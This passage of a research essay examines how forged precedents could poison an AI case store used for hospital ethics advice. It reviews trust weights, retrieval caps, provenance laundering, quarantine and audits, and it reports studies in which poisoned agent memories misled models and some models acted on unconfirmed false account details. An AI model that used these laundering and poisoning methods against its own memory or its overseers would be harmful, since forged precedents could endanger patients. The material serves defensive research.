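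Xu and colleagues find the same weakness across the field. Defences often rely on planted text looking unusual, but attackers increasingly write fluent text that resembles the text around it.

### The rare question

These defences work best when there are plenty of sound texts about the question, and a case store often has few. Suppose a patient refuses to let anyone tell his sister that she may have inherited a serious disease. The hospital's store has only two such cases, and in both the committee decided to warn the relative. If the system retrieves five cases, three forgeries labelled "keep confidence" are enough to fill the other places and win the vote. Retrieving 15 cases would mostly add decisions about a different problem, violent former partners.

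Once false passages outnumber the useful sound ones, no method of combining the texts can fix the problem, because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. Weighting by rank makes the problem worse because, as Shen and colleagues note, the top results may carry most of the weight on niche questions.

A vote needs a margin of at least $2r+1$ to withstand $r$ forgeries in the worst case. Withstanding three therefore takes at least seven sound cases that agree. If the hospital's 400 decisions were spread evenly over 80 kinds of question, each kind would have five, enough to withstand two forgeries if all five agreed.

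A system can send rare questions to people instead, as the one at Xiaohongshu does. But a single forged near-copy defeats that safeguard, because the question now appears to have a precedent. The hospital could require one answer to lead by seven among close cases before the system answers without the committee. A forger would then need at least seven false cases to settle a question that had no precedents. With only five decisions on each kind of question, though, every request would go to the committee.

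## Can trust weights stop false precedents from deciding cases?

A hospital that demanded a lead of seven among close cases would send nearly everything to its committee. It could require a smaller lead if its system could distinguish the committee's own decisions from records that anyone might have submitted. One way to use that information is a trust weight, a number attached to each stored case that raises or lowers the case's rank in the search or the value of its vote.

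In the tests so far, a small trust weight did nothing against planted records, and a weight large enough to help also excluded legitimate ones. Those tests used personal facts, payments and patient records. Nobody has tested trust weights on a store of ethical decisions.

A system can base a record's trust weight on its content, source or derivation. It can judge the content by, for instance, having a language model look for signs of an attack. The source is the person or channel that supplied the record, and the system can judge it by how reliable it has been. The derivation is the set of earlier records from which someone built the new one.

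Courts weigh precedents mainly by which court issued them. A supreme court's ruling outweighs a trial judge's, even if the trial judge's is better written. But rank matters only among precedents that apply, so in a case about medical confidentiality, a supreme court ruling about parking permits doesn't displace a trial judge's ruling about confidentiality.

The idea of using derivation in case-based reasoning goes back at least to *Case Provenance* (Leake and Whitehead, 2007). Leake and Whitehead observed that these systems routinely recorded the results of past problem-solving but not how they had arrived at each new case. They proposed keeping that history, especially where feedback may come late. In experiments on two data sets, they used it to spread repairs through the store and to choose where to look for faults. If someone at the hospital discovered that case 401 was wrong, they could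 use such a history to find every later decision that had relied on it.

A history of this kind shows what influenced a decision, which may differ from what justifies it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. They reviewed 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and found that few reported protecting traces against tampering.

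### Plain false statements

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports the fullest test of a trust weight. It studies Aegis, an open-source memory for AI agents made by Karunanidhi's own company. The test questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 sessions of old chat. Aegis stored each exchange separately, roughly 250 per question, then retrieved 15 and passed them to a language model. The model had to answer from those 15 or say that they didn't contain the answer.

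For each of 120 questions, another model wrote three short exchanges that gave the same wrong answer. In one, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant says 15, when the true number is 20. The exchanges reused the question's key words but contained no hidden instructions, and nobody tuned them against the search. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted exchange ranked first for every question, and planted text filled a fifth of the retrieved places.

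Before storing an entry, Aegis checks its format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules against known attack phrases, and uses a language model to classify it if the source is doubtful. These checks rejected none of the 360 planted exchanges, although they caught 83% of instructions hidden in other text in a separate test. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen of the same kind wouldn't help, because the only thing wrong with the exchanges was that they were false, and a screen would need the correct answers to detect that. A screen for precedents would likewise need the committee's actual decisions.

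### How large must the weight be?

Aegis's other defence is a trust weight at retrieval. The label depends on the channel. In this test, the genuine conversation counted as "internal", with a trust value of 0.7. Web pages, the output of tools and text from other agents count as "untrusted", with a value of 0, and Karunanidhi gave the planted exchanges that label. Leaving aside some smaller terms for things like age, a record with similarity $s$ and trust value $\tau$ gets the score

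$$\text{score} = w_s\, s + w_t\, \tau,$$

where $w_s$ is the weight on similarity and $w_t$ is the weight on trust. Let $s_T$ and $\tau_T$ belong to a trusted record, and $s_P$ and $\tau_P$ to a planted one. The trusted record stays ahead if

$$w_s s_T + w_t \tau_T > w_s s_P + w_t \tau_P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s_P - s_T < \frac{w_t\,(\tau_T - \tau_P)}{w_s}.$$

The left side of the last inequality is the attacker's advantage in similarity, and the right side is the largest advantage that the trust weight can offset. Aegis shipped with $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$, which set this limit at $0.15 \times 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175$. The planted exchanges exceeded it because they were 0.32 more similar to the question than the genuine evidence was. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$, which raised the limit to 0.544.

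| Memory | Accuracy | Planted text ranked first | Places filled by planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust weight | 0.300 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Poisoned, shipped weight | 0.317 | 87% | 20.0% |
| Poisoned, raised weight | 0.475 | 2% | 8.8% |

The shipped weight made no detectable difference (p = 0.80). The raised weight recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. It nearly always kept planted text out of first place but not out of the 15-record window, probably because the margin applies to each pair of records separately. A planted exchange can rank below the true evidence but above the fifteenth-best match, which is much less similar to the question. Even a low place may be enough to influence a language model that reads all 15 records together.

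A case store may be easier to protect on common questions. Past cases are written much like new requests, so a forger gains little by imitating the request if the store already holds a close genuine precedent. In the toy example, the forged case beat the best genuine one by only 0.99 to 0.96, and even the trust weight that Aegis ships with would have put the genuine case first. The forger gains more when the nearest genuine precedent is only loosely related.

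### When honest records carry the untrusted label

The raised weight takes $0.35 \times 0.7 = 0.245$ off the score of every untrusted record, and a perfect match adds only 0.45 for similarity. A trusted record with a similarity of 0.5 beats any untrusted record, even one that matches the question exactly. In a store of cases on related subjects, some trusted record will nearly always be that similar.

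Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory to test how raising the trust weight affects harmless material. In one, about 19% of the memory was harmless text labelled untrusted, alongside the planted exchanges. Raising the weight increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This overstates the benefit of the weight, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, so ranking it lower also removed distractions.

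The other version contained no planted text, but the exchanges with the true answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 without the trust weight and 0.0417 with it. With the weight, the search didn't return the evidence for any question. In the poisoned memory, the same weight had let through some planted text that was also labeled untrusted. That text had the advantage of being worded like the question.

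This was an extreme case, because the evidence for every question was untrusted. By the same arithmetic, if 10% of the evidence in a memory were untrusted, about 10% of the answerable questions would become unanswerable.

Suppose the hospital labels its own committee's decisions trusted and decisions borrowed from other hospitals untrusted. If the only decisions about warning a sister of an inherited disease are borrowed, the extra weight on trusted decisions would make the search return the committee's decisions about violent former partners instead. In Karunanidhi's test, the model usually declined to answer when the answer was missing. A program that counts votes would instead decide the sister's case by counting the decisions about former partners.

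*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies similarity by trust instead of adding the two. A record's trust value is the product of several factors, including the trust in its least trusted source and a deduction for each time an agent rewrote it. An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies the value by 0.25.

Under multiplication, an untrusted record with a similarity of 0.8 beats only otherwise identical trusted records below 0.2. Under addition with Aegis's raised weights, it beats those below 0.256, so multiplication is slightly harsher on this record. Multiplication is gentler on weaker matches, since an untrusted record at 0.5 still beats trusted ones below 0.125, while under addition it beats none with a positive similarity. But few trusted cases in a hospital's store would be that unrelated to a request.

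Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 invented workplace tasks. It allowed an unsafe action in 1.5% of them, compared with 8.6% when the researchers switched off the trust values. But in the tasks that involved poisoned records, no attack succeeded with or without the trust values. The main defense against those attacks was a separate check on the ancestry of the supporting records just before the agent acts. Without that check, 35% of the attacks succeeded. The tasks also came with explicit labels for the trust and condition of each source, which a real store would have to obtain for itself.

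### Reserving places for trusted cases

Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of an added trust weight works when similarities are spread as they were in Aegis, and proposes capping how many of the retrieved places untrusted records may fill. Untrusted forgeries then can't take more places than the cap allows, however similar they are, and honest untrusted records can still be retrieved. Karunanidhi didn't build or test such a cap, but for a system that counts votes, we can calculate how much protection it gives with simple arithmetic.

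Say the window has 15 places and untrusted cases may fill at most three. The 12 nearest trusted cases are then always in the window. Suppose $a$ of them vote for one label and $b$ for the other. At worst, the remaining three places all go to the losing side, so the decision stands if

$$a > b + 3, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a - b > 3.$$

With 12 votes, the lead is always an even number, so the narrowest safe split is 8 to 4, which becomes 8 to 7 at worst. A split of 7 to 5 can become 7 to 8. Once the three places are full, further forgeries change nothing, as long as they all carry the untrusted label. Without a cap, four forgeries can overturn a vote of 11 to 4.

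Reducing the weight of untrusted votes protects much less if the number of places they can take isn't limited. Suppose an untrusted vote counts for a fifth of a trusted one. In the vote of 11 "warn" to 4 "keep confidence", six forgeries that displace "warn" cases leave 5 votes to 5.2, and the decision changes. Even if untrusted votes counted for nothing, eight forgeries would change the decision by displacing eight "warn" cases, leaving 3 votes to 4.

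If the hospital allows at most one untrusted case in its window of five, that case can't change the result as long as the four trusted cases favor one answer by more than one. The five cases nearest to the doctor's request split 3 to 2 for "warn", and an untrusted case would replace the furthest of them. If the furthest is a "keep confidence" case, the other four split 3 to 1 and the untrusted case can't change the result. If it is a "warn" case, they split 2 to 2 and the untrusted case breaks the tie.

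A cap also has weaknesses. Forged near-copies of the request can take all the untrusted places and crowd out the honest decisions from other hospitals. On a rare question, the places reserved for trusted cases fill up with irrelevant ones, which then outvote the only relevant precedents.

Courts avoid the second problem by asking whether a precedent applies before asking which court decided it. A case store could do the same by applying the cap only to cases that someone has marked as precedents, as in case law grounding. The cap would then have to be a share of those cases, since three untrusted votes would outweigh one trusted vote. Nobody has tried this combination, and the arithmetic would not guarantee a limit on the influence of untrusted cases if a language model read the retrieved cases together.

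### Who sets the score?

A cap and a weight both depend on the label being right. Sunil and colleagues had a language model give each new record a trust score from 0 to 1, based mostly on its content. The model judged whether the agent's output was safe, relevant and correct, and other checks searched for suspicious phrases such as "Refer patient A to patient B". They then sent an agent 101 requests meant to make it confuse two patients' records.

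When GPT-4o-mini was the guard, it scored all 23 records that reached the scoring stage at 0.4 or less and rejected them, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the guard, the system accepted 82 of 151 records, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were planted. A second filter, which at retrieval ignores records with scores below 0.5, would have removed none of them. The researchers concluded that the scores reflected the model's confidence rather than the records' safety.

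Their system also lowers a record's trust as it ages. That may suit facts that go out of date, but in a store of precedents, the committee's founding decisions would lose trust while a forgery added last week would keep nearly all of its trust.

Scoring the source by its behaviour avoids having to judge each text. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory shared by several AI agents that gives each agent a trust score of

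$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ grows with good behaviour and $\beta$ with bad. An agent starts at two thirds and loses permission to write or delete if it falls below 0.3. In simulations of 200 operations, agents that always behaved well ended at about 0.95, and one that poisoned the memory throughout ended at about 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

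The system would therefore block such a source eventually, but half a dozen forged cases could be in the store by then. If every good or bad record counted equally, a source with 100 good records would need 238 bad ones to fall below 0.3. Bhardwaj makes penalties larger than rewards to speed this up. But the system can penalize a source only if it detects something wrong, such as a contradiction, flagged content or a sudden burst of activity. A manager who submits one false "keep confidence" case a month gives it little to detect. A ward that honestly disagrees with the older decisions would look much the same to the system, and might lose trust even though it is right.

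In that version the score controlled only who could write, not ranking. A later version was supposed to make facts from less trusted sources fade faster. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the program ran this formula for every fact, but it never had any effect because the program looked for each fact's author in a table with no author column and then treated every source as fully trusted. A neighbouring table held author entries for about 70% of the facts.

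Another part of the system was meant to learn which sources were reliable. After 629 observations, all 37 sources still had their starting score of 0.5, because the system had recorded every outcome as exactly neutral. Repeated neutral outcomes also make this type of score harder to change. One good outcome raises a new score by 0.167, but after 200 neutral outcomes it raises the score by only 0.0025.

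A hospital could easily end up with the same problem, since most warnings have no clear outcome to learn from.

Aegis's shipped weight had no effect either, and neither program showed any sign of the fault in normal operation. The owner of a case store can check for this fault by adding a dummy case to a copy of the store, switching the case's label between trusted and untrusted, and seeing whether the case's rank and the decision change.

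### Laundering

An attacker who can't overcome a record's low trust weight can try to change the record's label. Making an untrusted record look trusted is called laundering, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to do it.

An attacker can exploit the agent's own summaries to make a forged case look trustworthy. Suppose the hospital's system reads a forged case from a ward and includes it in a monthly digest of decisions. Because the system wrote the digest, a later search may treat it as trusted. Much the same happens each time the system follows a forged case and stores its decision as a new precedent.

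A trusted tool can also repeat the attacker's text, for instance if the hospital's policy search quotes the forged case. Or the attacker can plant several records that confirm one another, like the manager's six invented cases.

Scoring records by their content fails because a poisoned summary reads like any other. Tracing which records each one was derived from, which Louck calls lineage, fails if the system infers these links from the text, because a paraphrase can hide a link and such systems often trust records with no clear link. In tests on three models, a stricter rule that distrusted such records cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero. But 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked, and the rule blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

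Louck's own method gives each record a fixed label when it arrives, based on the channel it came through. Anything the agent writes after reading untrusted material is also labeled untrusted, however harmless it looks. So is the output of a trusted tool if untrusted material went into it. An untrusted record can lead to a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action.

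To test the reasoning, Louck wrote a small mathematical model of an agent's memory and had a program examine every state it could reach. The model counts as safe if no untrusted record ever triggers a consequential action without such confirmation or approval. The program established three results:

- If the system judges records by their content, or by links that an attacker can alter through the content, some sequence of steps breaks safety. The program found one: write an untrusted record, paraphrase it, act on it.
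- If the system doesn't fix the origin when it stores a record, safety can also fail.
- If it fixes the origin and requires two confirmations or the user's approval, safety holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the last result to larger memories with a further argument. The program checked part of that argument, and the rest is reasoning by hand. The guarantee also assumes that every record gets the right label when it arrives.

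Louck then ran simulated attacks on eight language models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Origin fixed on arrival | 0% | 0% |

All four versions allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. Louck programmed both the new defence and its rivals, and the zeros follow from the rule whatever the language model does. The table is therefore more an illustration of the argument than a prediction of how commercial products would perform.

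Insiders are harder to stop. In a further test on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source failed, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations stopped that attack too. Louck's system counted two sources from the same organisation as one. The hospital would likewise have to count the ward's forms and archive as one source if the manager could edit both.

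*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar defence, in which the platform labels each memory by the channel it came through, never by its text. It has the same weak point, since it fails if the platform assigns the wrong label. The manager is authorised to use the ward's form, so if the hospital labels everything from that form as trusted, all six forgeries will keep the wrong label.

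### Is a value judgment an action?

Louck's guarantee covers consequential actions such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. Untrusted records can still influence the agent's answers, though the agent shows where those records came from. Louck calls this bias "mitigated, not eliminated", and found that it stayed high under every defence.

A moderation system that removes a post by itself is acting, so the guarantee could apply to it. The hospital's system only drafts advice, and the doctor decides whether to call the police. In Louck's terms the draft is an answer, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much a forged precedent can shape it. But the draft may well determine what the doctor does, and a person who goes unwarned as a result is in as much danger as if the system had made the decision itself.

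Some language models make the same distinction themselves. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as back-office assistants that kept a memory over 60 sessions. The models read documents containing false details, such as a supplier's new bank account. In one condition, the model could see whether each memory was trusted, but nothing stopped it from using an untrusted one. The table shows how often each model used an untrusted memory when it had no trusted one on the subject.

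| Model | Requests to act | Requests for a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet never paid an unconfirmed account, but it put one into a draft payment sheet almost half the time. Including the account is sensible if somebody checks the draft, but at the hospital the draft is what the system delivers.

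In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. Showing trust labels might therefore be enough for questions that the committee has already decided, but fail on rare ones, which may have no trusted precedent to choose. Even that is uncertain, because two account numbers for one supplier plainly conflict, while two precedents can disagree and both be genuine.

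Without a defence, planted details led to a wrong action 2 to 93% of the time over the whole test, depending on the model. Visible labels cut this to 1% or less for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When the software enforced the labels and asked a simulated user to confirm doubtful values, the rate was zero for five models and about 5% for Llama. But with this defence and no attacker present, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, 3 to 14 points fewer than without the defence.

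The hospital could treat each recommendation as an action and require confirmed precedents behind it. Just as two independent sources can confirm a bank account number, the hospital could use the committee's minutes and the patient's file to confirm that a case existed and that the committee decided it as recorded. This would expose cases the manager invented. But it wouldn't show whether the committee was right, so a real decision that someone had slanted would pass.

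Inherited labels would also spread quickly. Suppose 10% of the stored cases are untrusted, the system retrieves five at random, and one untrusted case is enough to make the new decision untrusted. Then $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of new decisions inherit the label. If the next round draws only on these new decisions, 93% inherit it. Real searches don't pick cases at random, but the label would still spread. Merging records can also spread it. When Motwani's software combined a user's own statement with an untrusted entry on the same subject, the result became untrusted and later expired. A forger could use this to make genuine decisions lose their trusted status.

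The hospital's data guardian could restore trust by approving each decision, as Louck's rule allows a user to do. But nearly every decision would soon need approval, and a guardian who approved them out of habit would mark decisions based on forged precedents as trusted. When Motwani had the simulated user approve half of the false values they were asked about, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose from about 5% to 15%.

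## Does quarantining new precedents keep the store sound?

A trust weight depends on a label that the system fixes when a case arrives, and the manager's forgeries arrive through an authorised form. Quarantine allows more time by keeping each new case out of retrieval until someone has checked it. The system promotes the case, or releases it into the store as a usable precedent, only after that check.

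Quarantine keeps out only the false cases that the check catches. A false case that passes the check keeps influencing decisions until someone finds and recalls it. The measurements so far come from AI agents' memories of facts and work procedures, so applying them to ethical decisions is an inference.

### How false cases build up

Suppose a group of hospitals shares a store that receives 1,000 new cases a month, 10 of them false. Review catches 90% of the false ones, so one a month gets in. If nobody removes false cases later, their number grows by 12 a year for as long as the store runs.

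Now suppose that audits find and remove 5% of the store's false cases each month. The number of false cases after $t$ months, $F_t$, then follows

$$F_{t+1} = 0.95\,F_t + 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_t = 20\,(1 - 0.95^t).$$

The number of false cases stops growing at 1/0.05, or 20, where monthly removals equal the one new arrival. The store approaches that level slowly, with about 9 false cases after one year and 14 after two.

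| Policy | False cases released per month | Yearly growth without removal | Final level with 5% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 120 | 200 |
| Review catches 90% | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| The same review after a three-month wait | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| A three-month wait in which new evidence exposes half of the rest | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |

Waiting alone doesn't change the last two columns. Each false case leaves quarantine three months later, but one still leaves every month. About 3,000 cases sit in quarantine, and the system has to decide without them. The wait helps only if something casts doubt on a false case during it, for example if a patient complains or a clerk can't find the case in the committee's minutes.

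Review can also reject sound cases. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the 990 sound ones, the store loses about 50 a month, or 594 a year, to keep out 108 false ones a year. That may be acceptable when the lost cases resemble hundreds of others. But reviewers are more likely to doubt an unusual case, which may be the only precedent on a rare question.

These averages probably overstate how well the defence works, because a forger doesn't submit cases at random. A forger who sees which submissions pass can write more like them, and the catch rate will then fall well below 90%. The forger can also aim every forgery at the same question. Four forgeries can overturn a vote of 11 to 4, so a forger who gets one accepted each month could do it in four months.

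False cases can also multiply if the system follows them and stores the results. If each one leads to 0.02 new false cases a month that pass review, the final level rises from 20 to $1/(0.05-0.02)$, or about 33. If each one leads to 0.05 or more, the number of false cases grows indefinitely.

### Which cases should wait?

The most cautious approach is to quarantine every new precedent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts each new record in a quarantined tier and promotes it after checking that its source is trusted and that whoever authorised it still has the authority to do so. Few systems work this way. Of the 435 works on agents with lasting memory that the paper classifies, 269 deal with retrieving records and 200 with writing them, but only 87 deal with validation.

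A cheaper policy holds back only suspicious cases. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, compared four policies using a test framework called MemGauge. They ran 11 language models on questions from two collections of long conversations, and gave each policy the same memory to work on:

- No management leaves every record available.
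- Quarantine by source holds back records from sources marked as untrusted.
- The numeric check holds back a new record if its numbers conflict with those in a trusted one.
- The idealised check keeps only records that agree with verified outcomes, such as a user's explicit confirmation. It assumes that this feedback is complete and always right.

The choice of policy changed accuracy by only 3 to 5% when there was no attack, but it changed the attacks' success rate by as much as 62%. Quarantine by source nearly eliminated an attack that planted false material through a tool. It gave little protection against MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user leads the agent to save false records, presumably because the policy tends to treat users' statements as trusted. The idealised check reduced the success of both attacks more consistently.

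Most of the separate figures come from a smaller test with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a memory of 500 records. In that test, quarantine by source cut MINJA's success from 52% to 37% without reducing accuracy. The numeric and idealised checks cut it further, but they lowered accuracy without an attack by 8 and 6 points respectively. Zang and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems with their built-in management on and off. Turning it on lowered attack success by 11 to 25 points, but the best system still gave the attacker's answer 17.6% of the time.

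The hospital's position resembles the MINJA test because the manager uses a trusted channel. The hospital can't use the better checks as they stand, because "warn" and "keep confidence" contain no numbers to compare and it has no verified outcomes for most warnings. A check that compared labels instead would hold back every honest decision that departed from the older ones.

### Degrees of waiting

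A store can also have several stages instead of a single gate. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that write software and use websites. Each lesson an agent draws from a task is first marked rejected, provisional or active, and the system may later summarise or archive it. Provisional lessons don't reach the agent.

A language model scores the task for completion, supporting evidence, valid execution and how widely the lesson applies. The lesson becomes active if the score is at least 0.70 out of 1 and the confidence is at least 0.60. In doubtful cases, the model looks at the task again, focusing first on the evidence and then on the risks.

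MemGuard keeps these scores with the record and uses them later to rank lessons, settle conflicts and choose what to archive. This seems worthwhile, since a version that used the scores only at the gate did worse than the full system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, those agents had error messages and test results to learn from, and nobody was attacking them. A hospital could still copy the practice by filing the reviewer's doubts with each promoted case, so that an auditor knows where to look first.

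A strict gate can lose items that turn out to be important. *Retention Consequence in Lifecycle Memory Control* (Han, 2026) simulated a stream of plausible items, only one of which mattered later. Designs that admitted little at the start lost that item every time. A design that stored everything kept it but filled the memory. Han's controller, which moves items through transient, working and durable stores, kept it using 31% of the space. The controller moves an item up only if it is well supported and losing it would have serious consequences. Estimating those consequences is the hard part in practice, and the simulation supplied the estimate. Still, the result is a good reason to leave a doubtful case about an inherited disease in quarantine instead of deleting it.

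Another approach is to let the system read an unchecked case, but only as a report. The store would record "Ward 6 says that the committee kept the confidence" instead of "The committee kept the confidence." *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested a memory that stores other people's statements in this form. That memory asserted none of the planted falsehoods in 42 trials, while memories that recorded statements as plain facts sometimes did. The test was small, and the planted texts weren't tailored to the system. In a store that counts votes, the wording would make no difference unless the program also left such reports out of the count.

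### What evidence should release a case?

Releasing a case once several others agree with it is unreliable, because the agreement may not be independent. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) studies this problem. Five AI agents that report the same thing may have made five separate discoveries, or they may all have read one outdated note, had the same prompt, used the same faulty tool or read one another's work.

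The GovMem program gathers similar observations and groups those with a common origin, so that a group doesn't count as several independent votes. It then looks for evidence against the claim the observations support and checks where that claim applies. Finally, it promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

They tested it on 120 possible memories from their own project's records. People had judged 67 of them safe to store. In the table, "wrongly promoted" is the share of automatic promotions that people had not judged safe.

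| Rule | Wrongly promoted | Sent to review | Safe memories promoted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote whatever appears | 44.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Check sources and scope | 37.1% | 4.2% | 98.5% |
| Ask a language model (GPT-5.5) | 9.7% | 37.5% | 97.0% |
| Review everything without independent support | 3.3% | 49.2% | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 69.2% | 44.8% |

GovMem cut wrongful promotion from 0.371 to 0.032, but mostly by promoting very little. It released 31 memories, one of them wrongly. On the 35 memories set aside for a final test, the wrongful promotion rate was 0.111, with an uncertainty range from zero to 0.375. The simpler rule of reviewing every memory that lacked independent support was about as safe and sent far fewer memories to human review. At GovMem's rate, the hospital group would have to review 690 of its 1,000 monthly cases, which would take 115 hours at ten minutes each.

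A breakdown of 83 of these memories shows the value of independent support more clearly. Of the 46 with independent support, 7 were unsafe to store. Of the other 37, whose support was copied, shared, unreliable or of unknown origin, 31 were unsafe.

A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how little correlated votes add. If $n$ votes have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as informative as

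$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With five votes and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. Five "warn" decisions drafted by the same language model, and approved by a guardian who had just read each draft, could easily be that closely related.

GovMem's results were worse outside the researchers' own project. Human reviewers judged 133 possible memories from public records of coding agents, chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. The reviewers rejected 114, wanted further review of 19, and found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected all eleven memories that had passed an earlier check for verified evidence. That evidence was usually routine output from testing software, a list of files, or an agent's own account of what it had tried. Because the sample was deliberately difficult, the result doesn't mean that agents never produce a memory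 worth keeping, but it does show that a record can look verified when it isn't.

### Who should review?

Human reviewers are also an imperfect check. Before they settled their differences, the two reviewers agreed on only 78 of the 133 items. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject an item or investigate it further, and they never both wanted to promote the same item. With a less suspicious collection, that much disagreement would make a 90% catch rate hard to sustain or even measure.

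The hospital's data guardian has already approved the system's draft, so asking the guardian to promote the same case would only repeat that opinion. The hospital could instead give a committee member the facts without the label, ask for a decision and compare it with the label. This would catch some cases with true facts but false labels, which a check of the facts alone would miss. It would also flag honest disagreements, so a mismatched case should go to the full committee rather than be discarded.

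Deciding a case blind doesn't show that it happened, so a second person would have to check the patient's file. Neither person should come from the ward that submitted the case.

### How courts hold back precedents

Legal systems have long limited which decisions can serve as precedents. US federal appeals courts, for example, mark most of their opinions as non-precedential. These opinions settle the dispute between the parties but don't bind later panels. Lawyers may cite those issued since 2007, and each court decides how much weight to give them.

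This resembles quarantine with hardly any promotion. Judges usually choose a ruling's status when they decide the case, long before anyone can see how well the ruling works. Critics also worry that a court can treat like cases differently if it doesn't have to follow its earlier rulings. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), an Eighth Circuit panel held that a court may not deny its decisions precedential force in this way. The full court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had become moot.

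Courts in Louisiana and many civil law countries follow *jurisprudence constante* (settled case law), under which a single decision doesn't establish a precedent, but a long series of agreeing decisions becomes highly persuasive, though it still ranks below legislation. For a case store, this would mean giving a new line of decisions little weight until several cases support it. One forged case would then have little effect, but a patient forger could add enough cases to form a series, and so could a system that keeps copying its own first answer.

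In China, the Supreme People's Court reviews cases before they enter the People's Court Case Database, which it opened in February 2024. Courts around the country propose the cases. Judges must search the database when they hear a case. They may draw on the reasoning of its ordinary reference cases but may not use one as the legal basis for a judgment.

A planted case would have to get past several levels of officials. But whoever controls the last level can keep out any line of decisions they dislike, and every court in the country then searches what remains. A hospital that let one data guardian decide which cases to promote would concentrate power in the same way on a smaller scale.

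### Editing the store afterwards

Builders of case-based systems have cleaned their stores for decades, though usually to remove honest errors or speed up the search. In 1972, Dennis Wilson proposed deleting a case if most of its nearest neighbours, typically three, have a different label. This removes a single forgery that sits among genuine cases. But if the manager has placed six "keep confidence" forgeries around one genuine "warn" case, the genuine case's three nearest neighbours are all forged. The rule then deletes the genuine case and keeps the forgeries, because most of each forgery's nearest neighbours are also forged.

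Sarah Jane Delany and Pádraig Cunningham used a different test in 2004 for a spam filter that worked from stored emails. They looked for stored emails that had caused the filter to misjudge others, and deleted each one if the filter could still, without it, correctly judge the emails that email had helped with. This test removes cases for the damage they do rather than for looking odd, so it suits a poisoned store better. It works only if someone knows which judgements were wrong. People can usually say whether an email was spam, but the hospital would need the committee to decide a sample of past requests again.

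Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, showed experimentally that deleting cases for speed can reduce the range of problems a system can solve. They proposed two deletion policies that take this into account. A case that no other case could replace should be among the last deleted. *Remembering to Add* applied similar thinking to choosing which cases to add. At the hospital, one of only two cases about inherited disease is harder to replace than one of 60 about threatened former partners, so an auditor who doubts an inherited disease case should investigate before deleting it.

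### Recalling a case that got through

Marking a bad precedent as withdrawn may have no effect. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve new software, and the new one did not. They then asked an ordinary question and let an agent act on what the memory returned.

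Two of the systems returned both policies, though one did so only after the researchers switched off a filter that is normally on. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials across nine language models, the agents took the action that the new policy forbade. An instruction to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text indicated which policy was outdated. When a filter kept revoked records out of the search, the rate was zero.

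That filter works only if lapsed records are reliably marked. When the researchers entered both policies as plain text and left the systems to detect the change, three of the five never recorded that the old policy had lapsed. The other two recorded it in 4 and 6 of the nine scenarios. The hospital shouldn't expect its system to detect from a committee memo that case 401 is no longer valid. A person has to mark the record, and the search has to exclude marked records before they reach the language model.

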